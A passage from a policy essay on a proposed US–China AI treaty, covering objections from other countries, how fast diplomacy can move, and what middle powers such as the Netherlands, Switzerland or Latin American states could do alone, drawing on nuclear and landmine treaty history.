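Other countries could reasonably object to a treaty that the two leading powers wrote for themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave five states a status that no other could acquire. India refused to join, calling it discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. An AI treaty that let the United States and China keep their chips but required every other country to get permission for theirs could produce similar holdouts.

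The order of the steps partly addresses this problem. Before the first limits, only the United States and China take on duties, and other countries lose nothing when the two exchange data. A third country would be worse off only if the two fixed the permanent rules before it had a say. The first limits could therefore expire after five years unless a larger group of members renewed them, and the technical body that interprets them could include scientists from other countries from the start. Some inequality would remain, because neither power would give up its veto over limits on its own companies. For most countries, the practical alternative is to have no say in what American and Chinese companies build.

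### Can diplomacy keep up with AI?

The experts at the Geneva talks have two years to write their text. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, it will fall to a ninth of today's level in that time. A compute limit agreed at the start of a negotiation of that length would be badly out of date by the end.

Governments can agree on a treaty much faster when they have prepared for it. American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 in less than two weeks, and it came into force that October. They had been negotiating since 1958, so they already had drafts and knew where they disagreed. They also left out underground tests, because they couldn't agree on inspections. Governments could prepare for an AI treaty by having a draft, trained inspectors and tested equipment ready before a crisis makes leaders willing to sign.

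This approach still risks taking too long. OpenAI and Anthropic leaders have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028, as IFP notes. Both companies have an interest in sounding close to success, but even if their estimates are several years too early, taking the steps one at a time could delay limits past the point when they would help most. Work on definitions, tests and trials should proceed in parallel in 2027. If a serious incident happened before that work was finished, the two governments could adopt a short freeze on the largest training runs, checked by switching off chips, and complete the remaining steps during the freeze.

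### What middle powers could do alone

Countries without frontier developers can agree on limits before the United States and China do. Latin American governments agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, a year before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and by 1979 all five nuclear powers had promised to respect the ban. A group of countries could similarly refuse to host training runs above an agreed limit. This wouldn't restrain an American company at home, but if the United States later adopted limits, the company would have fewer places to move its training runs.

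Some countries have more direct leverage. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, so the Netherlands could refuse to license new ones for factories that don't record the serial number of every AI chip. Acting alone, it would risk retaliation from both powers and from its own customers. The threat would be more credible if Japan and South Korea attached the same condition to their equipment and memory chips.

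Middle powers could also build what a treaty would need. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification and on guidelines for automated AI research. A country acceptable to both the United States and China, perhaps Switzerland or Singapore, could host the first verification trials. Others could offer asylum to whistleblowers or share reports of AI incidents among themselves. Australia wouldn't have learned about OpenAI's agent through the channel between Washington and Beijing, but a group of 20 countries that passed on every report could make such a breach much harder to keep secret.

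If the Geneva process fails, governments could negotiate the rules on weapons elsewhere. After the same forum failed to ban landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing countries to write a treaty outside it. They finished in 14 months, and 122 countries signed in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and several countries near Russia have recently left. A treaty on superintelligence written that way would lack the United States and China, the two members it needed most, but they would have a finished text to join.
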